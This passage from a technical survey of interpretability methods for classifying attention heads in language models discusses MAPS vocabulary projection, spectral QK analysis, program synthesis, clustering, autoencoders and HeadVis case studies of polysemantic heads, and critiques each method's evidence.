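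The formula assumes a head in a later layer receives something like the token's original embedding. To make this assumption more realistic, Elhelo and Geva pass the embeddings through the model's first feed-forward block before building the table. They skip this step for first-layer heads, which come before that block, and for Llama-3.1 70B, where they got better results without it.

### Scoring a relation

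A table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhelo and Geva check only small parts of it. They write down a relation, such as country to capital, as a set $D_R$ of token pairs $(s,t)$. A head's score is the share of pairs for which $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries in the row for $s$, written $m_s$:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\big]$$

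Here is the calculation for an invented head and five pairs:

| Country | Capital | Rank of the capital in the country's row | Counts with k = 10 | Counts with k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 1 | yes | yes |
| Egypt | Cairo | 4 | yes | yes |
| Bulgaria | Sofia | 9 | yes | yes |
| Chile | Santiago | 18 | no | yes |
| Japan | Tokyo | 240 | no | no |
| **Score** | | | **3/5 = 0.6** | **4/5 = 0.8** |

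Elhelo and Geva use $k = 10$ for most relations and $k = 25$ for the Llama models, whose vocabularies have about 130,000 tokens instead of 50,000. Both values are about 0.02% of the vocabulary. For copying, they use stricter values of $k = 1$ and $k = 3$.

To measure suppression, MAPS reverses the signs in the row, so a pair counts if the capital is among the tokens the head lowers most. The invented head would score zero on this version.

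A head "implements" a relation if it scores at least 0.15. This threshold is lenient, since the GPT-2 vocabulary has 43 usable country–capital pairs and a head needs only seven of them. But heads rarely reach it by chance. Elhelo and Geva tested matrices of random numbers with the same average and spread as the real weights, and in five of the six models no random matrix passed for any relation. In the sixth, GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

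A more serious problem is that a head can pass the test for a relation without being specific to it. Given "France", a head might promote many associated words, with both "Paris" and "French" in its top ten. It would then count as both a capital head and a language head, although "words associated with a country" would describe it better. In Pythia 12B, 31 heads pass the test for capitals and 30 pass the test for languages. If these are mostly the same heads, the two labels may often describe the same function.

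### What six models contain

The study covers GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. It uses 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (such as word to first letter), knowledge (country to capital), linguistic (adjective to comparative) and translation (English to Spanish). Both words in a pair must be single tokens, and for each model Elhelo and Geva dropped any relation with 30 or fewer such pairs in its vocabulary. That left 19 relations for the Llama models, 18 for GPT-2 xl and Phi-2, and 15 for the Pythia models. Only the Llama models had enough pairs for translation.

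In all six models, most of the classified heads are in the middle and upper layers. Some relations are common, such as adjective to comparative, for which between 8 and 47 heads pass. Others are nearly absent, such as homophones like "steal" and "steel", for which only two heads pass across all six models, both in Llama-3.1 70B.

Elhelo and Geva report that the highest score for a given relation is similar across models, and take this as support for the idea that different networks learn similar functions. The scores for five of the models support this only for some relations:

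| Highest score of any head | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Name copying | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Word to antonym | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Word to first letter | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
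| Word to homophone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Every model except Llama-3.1 8B has a head that covers most of the capitals. The best head for first letters covers a third of the pairs in GPT-2 xl and nearly all in Llama-3.1 70B. Scores for a relation within a model spread over a wide range instead of forming a small high-scoring group, so the 0.15 threshold has the same weakness as the cut-offs for retrieval heads.

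Between 20% and 36% of the classified heads suppress at least one relation. GPT-2 xl has 23 heads that suppress names, and one head in Pythia 12B suppresses every name tested. MAPS cannot show whether these heads work like the copy-suppression head L10H7 in GPT-2 small, because that head is distinctive partly for when it attends to a word.

Many heads qualify for relations in more than one category. They make up 38% of the classified heads in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in each Pythia model and 11% in each Llama model. Elhelo and Geva conclude that heads in smaller models tend to perform more functions, and suggest that Llama-3.1 8B may be an exception because of its grouped-query attention. These figures are minimums, because a head that handles both capitals and languages counts as having only one category, knowledge, and functions that are not on the list don't count. The autoencoder survey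 of GPT-2 small, which had no fixed list, estimated that at least 90% of heads perform several functions.

In the Llama models, heads in the same group often implement the same relation, or one promotes what another suppresses. Their shared $W_V$ makes this likely, because they extract the same information from the token they attend to and differ only in what $W_O$ does with it. If one head's $W_O$ were the exact negative of its neighbour's, it would suppress everything the neighbour promotes. Four capital heads in one group are therefore weaker evidence that the function recurs than four in separate layers.

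### Comparing the labels with what the model does

To test whether heads behave as their weights suggest, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". They projected each head's output at the last word onto the vocabulary and checked whether the target, here "London", was among the top $k$ tokens. This gave every head a second score for each relation, which they compared with the score from its weights.

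In one version of this test, each head could attend only to the last word. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.44 (occupation to workplace) to 0.95 (name copying), and most were above 0.7. This version nearly repeats the MAPS calculation, because a head that attends to one token multiplies that token's vector by the head's OV circuit. So it mainly tests whether the vector still resembles the embedding that went into the table.

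In the harder version, the heads attended as they normally would. Most correlations in Llama-3.1 8B changed little, although the one for last letters fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The drops were often larger in older models. The correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.45 for copying in Pythia 6.9B, and from 0.97 to 0.70 for name copying in GPT-2 xl.

The labels also applied to words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, even though MAPS scores only single tokens. In 53 of 64 comparisons across three models, the correlation for such words was either higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower. The largest drop was 0.13.

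In the ablation test, Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts that required a relation, such as "The capital of France is", and zeroed the outputs of the heads with the highest scores for it. For comparison, they removed equally many random heads. They also checked whether removing the relation's heads damaged control tasks, which required other relations. These are some of the results:

| Model and relation | Heads above 0.15 | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing relation heads | After removing random heads | Control tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
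|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 28 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 5 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, noun to pronoun | 8 | 35 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97, 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 3 | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95, 0.97 |
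| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 28 | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92, 0.92 |

Removing the heads for capitals left the models unable to name capitals, but they did as well as before on the control tasks. The heads for comparatives were less specific, since removing them also damaged other tasks. The Llama models could still handle some relations after every head with a score for them was removed. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, could still map nouns to pronouns without 35 such heads, including one with a score of 0.57. Either other components can do the same work or the model never relied on these heads for the task.

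The experiment also removed far more heads than MAPS labeled. Elhelo and Geva zeroed heads with any score above zero, up to a limit of 150, or 250 in the largest model. The damage therefore supports ranking heads by score, but it does not show that 0.15 is the right threshold.

### Relations that nobody thought to list

A list of 20 relations will miss most of what heads do. Elhelo and Geva's answer is a second procedure that starts from the head:

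1. For each token, with embedding $e_t$, compute $\lVert e_t W_V W_O\rVert / \lVert e_t\rVert$, which measures how strongly the head's OV circuit acts on it.
2. Take the 30 tokens with the highest values.
3. For each of these, list the five tokens that the head promotes most.
4. Ask GPT-4o to describe any pattern in the list, or to answer that there is none.

The analysis covered all 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. One head in Pythia turns periods of time into longer ones, such as "week" into "month" and "month" into "year". Another links historical figures to dates, and a head in GPT-2 xl connects terms from science fiction and fantasy.

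Five graduate students checked GPT-4o's output for a random sample of 272 heads. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of its errors, or about 17% of the sample, it described a pattern that the students could not see, so roughly a quarter of the patterns it reported were probably not there. It rarely missed a real pattern, and the students rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor.

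The two procedures work better together than either does alone. A description in words, such as "extends a period of time", can't be used directly to find heads of that type in another model, but someone could turn it into a set of token pairs and use the first procedure to score every head in that model.

### When a head attends, and what early layers do

MAPS leaves out the QK circuit, so its labels can correctly describe what a head is able to write, but not how reliably the head writes it on a given prompt. For example, L8H11 in GPT-2 small scores 0.88 for name copying, but on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, its output promoted the name in only 23% of cases. The figure was 92% on a prompt that listed names, each followed by an arrow and the same name again.

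MAPS therefore also merges types that other methods separate. It classifies all three Name Movers in GPT-2 small as name copiers and both Negative Name Movers as suppressors of names, which agrees with the circuit study. It also finds 21 more name copiers, six of which are known Backup Name Movers. Regular and Backup Name Movers differ in when they act, and the OV circuit contains no information about that. The circuit study had not listed the other 15 heads. When Elhelo and Geva forced these heads to attend to the name, they found a correlation of 0.94 between the scores from weights and the scores from outputs. These heads evidently can copy names, even if they play no part in that circuit.

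Elhelo and Geva acknowledge the gap and suggest adapting MAPS to the QK circuit. Dar and colleagues had already projected that circuit onto the vocabulary, which gives a table of which tokens attract attention from each token. Such a table could help with heads that respond to particular words, but it would be of little use for a previous-token head, which attends by position, or for an induction head that relies on what an earlier head has written. Yamagiwa and colleagues get closer to capturing that reliance with their projection kernel. In GPT-2 small, it shows a strong overlap between what the previous-token head L4H11 writes and what the induction heads use for their keys.

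The low number of classified heads in early layers is also partly due to the method. Vocabulary projection assumes that a vector inside the model uses the same directions as the final output, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls its primary limitation. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads compute general features for later layers, and propose studying them with learned linear maps or patching. The second procedure also found patterns for only 20% to 60% of heads in the early and last layers, compared with 60% to 96% elsewhere. A later method from Geva's group, for neurons in feed-forward blocks, still depends on projection, and *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) found that it beat chance by the most in middle to late layers. An early head without a MAPS label may therefore be doing something important that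 can't be expressed as a pair of words.

### Sorting heads by their QK circuits

*Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes classifying heads without using texts or relations. It uses the singular values of the QK circuit, which measure how strongly a head weights each direction along which it compares queries with keys. A head with 128-dimensional queries has at most 128 nonzero singular values. The post squares these values, rescales them to make heads comparable, and sorts the resulting distributions into six clusters. It applies this method to models from the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families, including one with 405 billion parameters.

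The average distribution in each cluster closely follows a gamma distribution. But the clustering algorithm returns as many clusters as the user requests, and the post uses six because that number made the plots clearer. The classes have only placeholder names, and the post leaves identifying their heads' functions to future work.

A related measure has since had some success. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, summarise a head's singular values $\sigma_k$ by their effective rank:

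$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal values give an effective rank of 4. If one value makes up 97% of the total and the other three make up 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Yang and colleagues found that heads with a low effective rank tend to attend further back in the text. They then limited half of the heads in each layer to the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens. When they limited the heads with the highest effective rank, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.55 on a set of long-text tasks, close to its normal 48.65. The score fell to 30.89 when they limited random heads, and to 23.31 when they limited the heads with the lowest effective rank.

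Yang and colleagues call the low-rank half "retrieval heads", although only 3% to 6% of heads qualify under Wu's test. The result also depends on the statistic used to summarize the singular values. Stable rank, another measure of how concentrated they are, scored 32.46, hardly better than choosing at random.

Spectral labels may not carry over between architectures either. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) used the eigenvalues of the QK circuit to measure how far it rotates vectors in the five strongest previous-token heads of each of seven models. These heads typically ranked between the 79th and 89th percentiles for rotation in the three models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, and between the 14th and 26th in the four that handle position in other ways. Applying a rule based on GPT-2 to Llama would therefore mean looking for previous-token heads at the wrong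 end of the scale.

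## Programs and clusters: deriving head types from data

A detector for induction or retrieval heads looks for a type that someone has already defined. Some researchers instead record how every head in a model behaves, then use a language model or a clustering algorithm to group heads that behave alike.

### A program for every head

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write a short Python function for each head. The function takes a sentence and returns a predicted attention pattern. Two people may disagree about whether a head fits a description such as "attends to related words", but a function makes exact predictions that anyone can check on new text. The researchers produced the functions in five steps:

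1. Run the model on TinyStories, a set of short and simple stories, and record each head's attention patterns.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list the pairs of tokens they connect.
3. Give the list to Claude Sonnet 4 and ask for a function that reproduces the patterns. The function can use standard software for analysing grammar.
4. Compare the predictions with the real patterns, show Claude the best and worst cases, and ask for a revision.
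5. Keep whichever version fits better on held-out stories.

They did this for all 1,664 heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. It cost about $150, or nine cents per head, so repeating it on other models would probably be affordable.

### How closely the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues score each program by intersection over union (IoU), which compares the real pattern $A$ with the predicted pattern $\hat{A}$:

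$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Identical patterns score 1, and patterns with nothing in common score 0. Here is the calculation for an invented head on the text "The cat sat", with a program that always attends to the first token:

| Current token | Head's weights on "The", "cat", "sat" | Program's weights | Sum of the smaller weights | Sum of the larger weights |
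|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| cat | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| sat | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| **Total** | | | **2.3** | **3.7** |

The score is 2.3/3.7, or about 0.62. Since every row sums to one in both patterns, the score depends only on $o$, the average share of attention that the two patterns have in common:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{o}{2-o}$$

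A score of 0.79, for example, means that the program places about 88% of the attention correctly.

The score gives every token equal weight, so a program can score well while missing the one behavior that makes a head useful. Suppose the Gemma head that responds to apostrophes attends entirely to the previous token at two positions in a 100-token text, and entirely to the first token at the other 98. A program that always attends to the first token would then score 98/102, or 0.96, without capturing anything about apostrophes.

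Hayes and colleagues scored each head's own program, and also looked for the best program among all those written for the same model:

| Model | Heads | Mean score, best program | Mean score, own program | Heads that another head's program fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 (0.61 in an appendix) | 0.46 | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.74 (0.67 in an appendix) | 0.28 | 99.9% |
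| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 0.79 | Not tested | Not tested |

BERT's programs fit worst, and most of its heads had low scores. The researchers attribute this to its training on hidden words, which lets heads attend in both directions.

The last column means that a head's own program was its best match for only about six heads in GPT-2 small and one in TinyLlama. Shuffling the programs among the heads at random would produce one such match on average. So the method produced a library of templates, some of which happen to fit many heads, rather than real explanations of individual heads.

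In Llama-3.2-3B, a small number of programs recur across nearly all layers. This could help in building a catalogue, since a template that fits many heads is close to what we mean by a head type. But the most common template in these models may be the least informative. Many heads attend mostly to the first token, the usual attention sink, and a program that does the same will fit them well. If a head gives the first token 80% of its attention throughout a text, this program scores 0.67.

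This may also explain why the mean score rises with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models are more specialised and therefore easier to describe, but the score would also rise if those heads put more of their attention on the first token. The baselines can't distinguish these explanations, because they either spread attention evenly or direct it to random tokens. A baseline that always attends to the first token would show how much the other programs add.

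The researchers also had the language model sort the programs into six categories, using the short descriptions in the code. Each head was assigned the category of its best program. In GPT-2 small, first-token programs dominate the early layers, and syntactic programs are more common in the middle layers. Hayes and colleagues warn that the first-token category may hide important differences, because its programs can behave differently on particular tokens.

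They also checked whether the categories have distinct attention patterns, requiring the average patterns of any two categories to have an IoU below 0.4. The categories failed this test in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B. They may still be a reasonable way to organise the code, but they are not six clearly separate kinds of attention.

### Running a model with programs in place of patterns

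A program can also replace a head's attention pattern while the model runs. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads one after another, starting with the best-fitting programs, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token. They could replace up to 25% of heads while raising perplexity on TinyStories by only 16%. Programs with higher IoU scores tended to raise perplexity less, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9.

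They then tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found no significant loss of accuracy with up to 30–40% of heads replaced. But each test used 200 questions, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points at 50% accuracy, so the tests could have missed a moderate loss.

A bigger problem is that some of these heads may have been doing very little. Using a program to keep such a head's attention on the sink is much like deleting the head. Replacing the best-fitting heads first probably makes this worse, because heads that do little this way are so easy to fit. Hayes and colleagues note that many high-scoring programs are simple, and that the small accuracy gains they sometimes saw after replacing a few heads may resemble the effect of pruning.

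A control experiment replaced heads with random programs from the wrong category. With 25% of heads replaced this way, TinyLlama answered 25.5% of questions correctly on both SciQ and ARC-Easy, two sets of science questions, about the same as guessing. So the choice of program clearly matters. But a wrong program can do more harm than deleting the head, because it forces an inactive head to write something.

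*How Far Does BERT Look At* (Guan, Leng and colleagues, 2020) reports that deleting all the heads that attend mainly to special tokens and punctuation lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 81.4% in a version of BERT-large trained to answer questions. Making the same heads spread their attention evenly instead lowered it to 53.2%. Deletion is therefore a fairer control than even attention for a first-token program.

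Even a perfect program would describe only a head's attention pattern, because the replaced head keeps its original OV circuit. For example, the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small could share one program. MAPS describes the OV circuit, so a label based on both methods would be more informative than one based on either alone.

### Grouping heads by their patterns

Clustering takes less work than writing programs and does not require a description of each head. Guan and colleagues summarised each of BERT-large's 384 heads with 21 numbers: its average attention to the current token, to each of four special tokens or punctuation marks, and to tokens in each of 16 distance ranges. They averaged these numbers over 1,000 question-answering texts and applied k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into however many groups the user chooses.

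They requested four and got groups much like the classes that Kovaleva and colleagues had defined by eye:

| Group | Share of heads | Where the heads attend | Accuracy after deleting the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26% | Widely, including distant tokens | 79.9% |
| Diagonal | 26% | Nearby tokens | 4.6% |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | Distant tokens and special tokens | 73.3% |
| Vertical | 13% | Special tokens and punctuation | 81.4% |

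The experiment supports the distinction between diagonal and dense heads, because deleting one group had a very different effect from deleting the other, even though the groups are about the same size. But the groups are far broader than a type like "induction head". For example, a previous-token head and a head that links adjectives to nouns could both be diagonal.

Averaging also hides heads that behave differently on different texts. Suppose one head attends to the previous token in code and to the first token in prose, while another always splits its attention equally between those two tokens. On equal amounts of code and prose, their averages would be the same.

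*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* avoids this by keeping a separate point for each pattern. It runs several language models on varied prompts, computes a set of handcrafted features for every pattern, and uses principal component analysis to reduce them to the few combinations that vary most. Each head is then a cloud of points. The first head in the example would have two clumps, and the second would have a single clump between them.

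The project measures the distance between every pair of clouds and uses the distances to place the heads on a map. Users can then look up a head's nearest neighbours, including heads in other models, without first choosing a number of types. Interactive tools also show where known classes of heads fall on the map. The project's page does not report how closely the members of each class cluster, which an auditor would need to know before labelling a head by its neighbours.

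### An image model for attention patterns

Handcrafted features capture only what someone thought to measure. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained an image model to learn the features instead. Their model, AP-MAE (Attention Pattern – Masked Autoencoder), treats a pattern over 256 tokens as a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The researchers split the picture into squares and hid half of them at a time, and the model learned by filling in the hidden ones. They put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale because otherwise the few tokens that receive most of the attention would have dominated the training.

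The researchers trained one AP-MAE for each of three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, on 72 million patterns each. They then tested each AP-MAE on patterns from the other two sizes. Moving between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models raised the error by at most about 10% over that on the AP-MAE's own model. Moving between either of these and the 15-billion-parameter model raised it by roughly 20% to 40%.

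Katzy and colleagues conclude that AP-MAE generalises to unseen models with only a minor loss. The evidence is narrow, though, because the models belong to one family and the test patterns came from code files cut to the same length. Filling in a missing part of an attention pattern is also easier than recognising what kind of head produced it. An image model could learn to continue stripes and diagonals in any transformer without learning which patterns come from the same type of head.

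To find recurring attention patterns, the researchers ran each StarCoder2 model on 11 tasks, most of which involved completing Java code, such as filling in a missing variable name or closing bracket. This produced about 110,000 patterns per head. Clustering the patterns from all heads together would have taken too much computing power, so they clustered each head's patterns separately. The resulting clusters show how many different patterns one head produces, but they do not sort heads into types, because cluster 3 in one head is unrelated to cluster 3 in another.

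Katzy and colleagues compared some clusters with known types by looking at examples. One cluster had strong diagonals, which reminded them of induction heads. But they describe its attention as highest on the preceding few tokens, which fits a local head at least as well, and they did not include an induction score in the comparison. Other clusters had vertical lines, like the rare-word head that Voita and colleagues found in translation models.

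Katzy and colleagues also found square patterns that they had not seen described before. The squares did not appear when the input was random tokens, so the researchers suggest that these patterns indicate meaningful computation, but they could also reflect the block structure of Java code. Two clusters with similar squares at different scales remained separate, which the researchers attribute to AP-MAE treating each picture as a whole rather than as a combination of smaller shapes. If the two patterns came from different heads, they could not have shared a cluster anyway.

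The clusters carry some information about behaviour. A classifier that saw only which cluster each head's pattern fell into predicted whether StarCoder2's answer was right with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would have given 50%. The researchers then disabled the heads that the classifier relied on most. This raised the largest model's number of correct answers by up to 271 on 2,000 end-of-line prediction prompts, half of which it had originally got wrong.

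Removing a few heads could raise accuracy whether their patterns were associated with right or wrong answers. The association is therefore not enough to tell whether a head helps the model, and labeling heads "helpful" or "harmful" would be premature. Disabling too many of these heads, typically a few hundred, made every answer wrong.

### Labelling heads by what their removal harms

Researchers can also group heads by the text that a model predicts worse without them. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this for a small model with two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward blocks. They replaced one head's output with its average, searched 100,000 training texts, and collected the 1,000 tokens whose prediction suffered most. They then checked each token against four patterns in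 a fixed order:

1. Induction, in which the token continues a sequence from earlier in the text.
2. Bracket matching, which includes quotation marks and pairs such as "neither" and "nor".
3. Skip n-grams, which are common phrases with a gap, such as "prevent ... from".
4. N-grams, which are common phrases without a gap.

A token counts towards the first pattern it fits, and the head gets the label that explains the most tokens, even if that isn't a majority. In the researchers' example, a head is labelled a bracket-matching head if brackets explain 30% of its tokens, n-grams 20% and skip n-grams 10%, with the other 40% unexplained.

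As a result, very different heads get the same label. Bracket matching explained 98% of the tokens for L1H5 (the sixth head in the second layer), 43.2% for L1H3 and 23.4% for L0H7. For L1H3, skip n-grams explained 32.6%, not much less than bracket matching. The order of the checks can also affect the result, since bracket patterns are a special case of skip n-grams.

The researchers recognised that the leading pattern might not be the right one and inspected both the explained and unexplained tokens by hand. For L0H7, they found many more tokens that involved brackets or something similar, such as text in capitals between double spaces, so the label has more support than the 23.4% figure alone provides. But the tokens are a very selective sample, about one in 100,000 if every text had the full 1,024 tokens, so they show where a head matters most rather than what it usually does.

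L0H7 also illustrates how an ablation test can give the same label to a head that performs a function and a head that only supplies information to the first. L0H7's attention is diffuse, while L1H5 attends to the opening bracket. Further experiments showed that when brackets are nested, L1H5 relies on input from a group of first-layer heads that includes L0H7. Removing L0H7 may therefore harm bracket matching mainly because L1H5 depends on its output.

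Similarly, removing either an induction head or the previous-token head it depends on makes the model worse at predicting repeated text. The researchers used attention scores to tell the two apart, so their taxonomy does not rest on ablation alone. The final list has two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads, and 11 "multigram" heads for common phrases, including three that specialise in brackets. Multigram is partly a leftover category, because it includes every head that did not fit the other types.

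### Choosing the number of clusters

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues compared these labels with clusters that they had derived in a completely different way. Their refined local learning coefficient estimates how complex a head is from how much the model's loss rises when they make small random changes to that head's weights:

$$\hat{\lambda} = 30\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss (the model's average prediction error), $w^*$ the trained weights, $w$ the changed weights, and 30 a scaling factor the researchers chose. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over changes that mostly keep the loss low. By the end of training, heads with a simple rule such as induction tended to have low values, and second-layer heads that had memorised many phrases had higher ones.

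The researchers calculated the coefficient throughout training and clustered the resulting curves. In the second layer, all four clustering algorithms separated the two induction heads from the other six. The results for the first layer were less clear. With two clusters, the algorithms grouped the current-token head with the previous-token heads and one multigram head. With three, some algorithms split off the current-token head and others split off that multigram head.

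Wang, Hoogland and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, because the standard measures of cluster quality did not work well with only eight curves per layer. Other studies have used similarly informal methods:

| Source | What it groups | Number of groups | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Heads, by where they attend | 4 | A plot of the heads, and whether people could interpret the groups |
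| *Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models* | Heads, by the singular values of their QK circuits | 6 | Clearer plots |
| Hayes and colleagues | Programs, by their descriptions | 6 | Grouping by a language model |
| Katzy and colleagues | Patterns, separately for each head | Varies | The clustering algorithm and its settings |
| Wang, Hoogland and colleagues | Heads, by their training curves | 2 to 4 per layer | Visual inspection |

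Choosing the number of clusters by eye is a problem when the clusters are supposed to confirm existing labels, because someone who knows the labels can try several numbers and keep the one that reproduces them. This objection doesn't apply to the induction heads in the second layer, which stayed separate from the other heads whatever the number of clusters.

Checking for stability does not solve the problem either. Guan and colleagues repeated their clustering ten times on random halves of the data, and about 95% of heads stayed in the same group. Versions with three or five clusters were also stable, but the researchers rejected them because people could not make sense of the groups, so the four types partly reflect what people find easy to recognise.

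## HeadVis: heads that do several jobs

Sorting heads into types works best if each head does one job. A single label for a head that does three unrelated jobs will leave out two of them. If several heads share a job, a label on one of them may describe something that head doesn't do alone.

Luger and colleagues found fuzzy induction heads with a tool called HeadVis, which they also used to study three other heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. One does three jobs, another probably does a single broad job, and the researchers only partly understand the third.

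### How the tool works

The researchers run the model on a large collection of text and compute several scores for each head, such as its induction score and how widely it spreads its attention. Plotting heads by these scores makes unusual ones easy to find. For each head, they can then read passages ranging from those where it attends most sharply to those where it barely responds. The code that Luger and colleagues released ignores the first token when ranking these passages, so a head doesn't count as active merely because it attends to the sink there.

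HeadVis also uses principal component analysis to plot a head's queries, keys and outputs at the token pairs for which the head writes the largest outputs. Separate clusters in these plots suggest that the head does more than one job.

The last step explains an attention score in terms of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe the method. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features $f_i$, each multiplied by how active it is. Because the score multiplies one position by another, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

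$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\;f_i\,W_Q W_K^\top f_j^\top$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ at the current token, and $b_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ at the earlier one. The full version has extra terms for constants and for what the features don't capture.

For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two pairs of features contribute separately to the attention on "Sue". One pair matches "Mary" with "token after Mary", as in ordinary induction, and the other matches "name of an aunt or uncle" with itself.

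The method explains the score for one pair of tokens, but a head's attention also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, because softmax normalizes across them. It also needs a dictionary of features trained on the same model, and the one for Haiku has 10 million features.

### The line-width head

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break and compare the count with the length of earlier lines. One of the heads that measure line width attends from each line break to the one before it.

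Luger and colleagues found that this head does two other things on ordinary text. Haiku's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from the second token to the first. It also joins the pieces of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at.

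The behaviours formed separate clusters in plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs. The researchers use such plots only to generate hypotheses, because directions with a lot of variation don't necessarily affect attention. Here the plots matched what they had seen in the text, and they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

Even a clear behaviour can have an unexpected limit. When the researchers put each year into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the example texts nor the feature attributions had shown any sign of a cut-off. A catalogue entry of "joins the two halves of a year" would therefore be wrong for 1990.

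A standard detector could also misclassify the head. The head attends to the previous token when it joins years or adjacent pieces of a word, so its previous-token score would be higher on text with many split words.

### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues had found heads that help Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. They asked Haiku when World War II ended and gave the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, labelled A to C. A "correct answer" feature was active on the tokens for 1945, which led the heads to attend to those tokens and copy the label "B". Weakening this feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one changed Haiku's answer.

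Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions in the texts that most activated one of these heads, even though "answer-selection head" would be a natural name for it. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud rather than clusters like those of the line-width head.

The feature attributions followed the same pattern on multiple-choice questions, a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, though the specific features differed. In each case, when the model was about to produce content of a kind it had marked as relevant, the head attended to that content and copied it.

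To test whether the head treats these features alike, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up in nearly the same direction. The closest matches also marked relevant content, in a wider range of contexts, although their directions in the residual stream were almost unrelated. For the line-width head, the same test on a year feature found only other year features.

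Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head does one general job, but they aren't fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on new text. The description "copies relevant content" could fit many heads, including most retrieval heads, so finding examples that match it is weak evidence that this head does one general job.

Kamath and colleagues found similar generality in heads that check whether a statement is right. When they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they didn't match. The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23, so a label based on either prompt alone would have been too narrow.

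### The same-set suppression head

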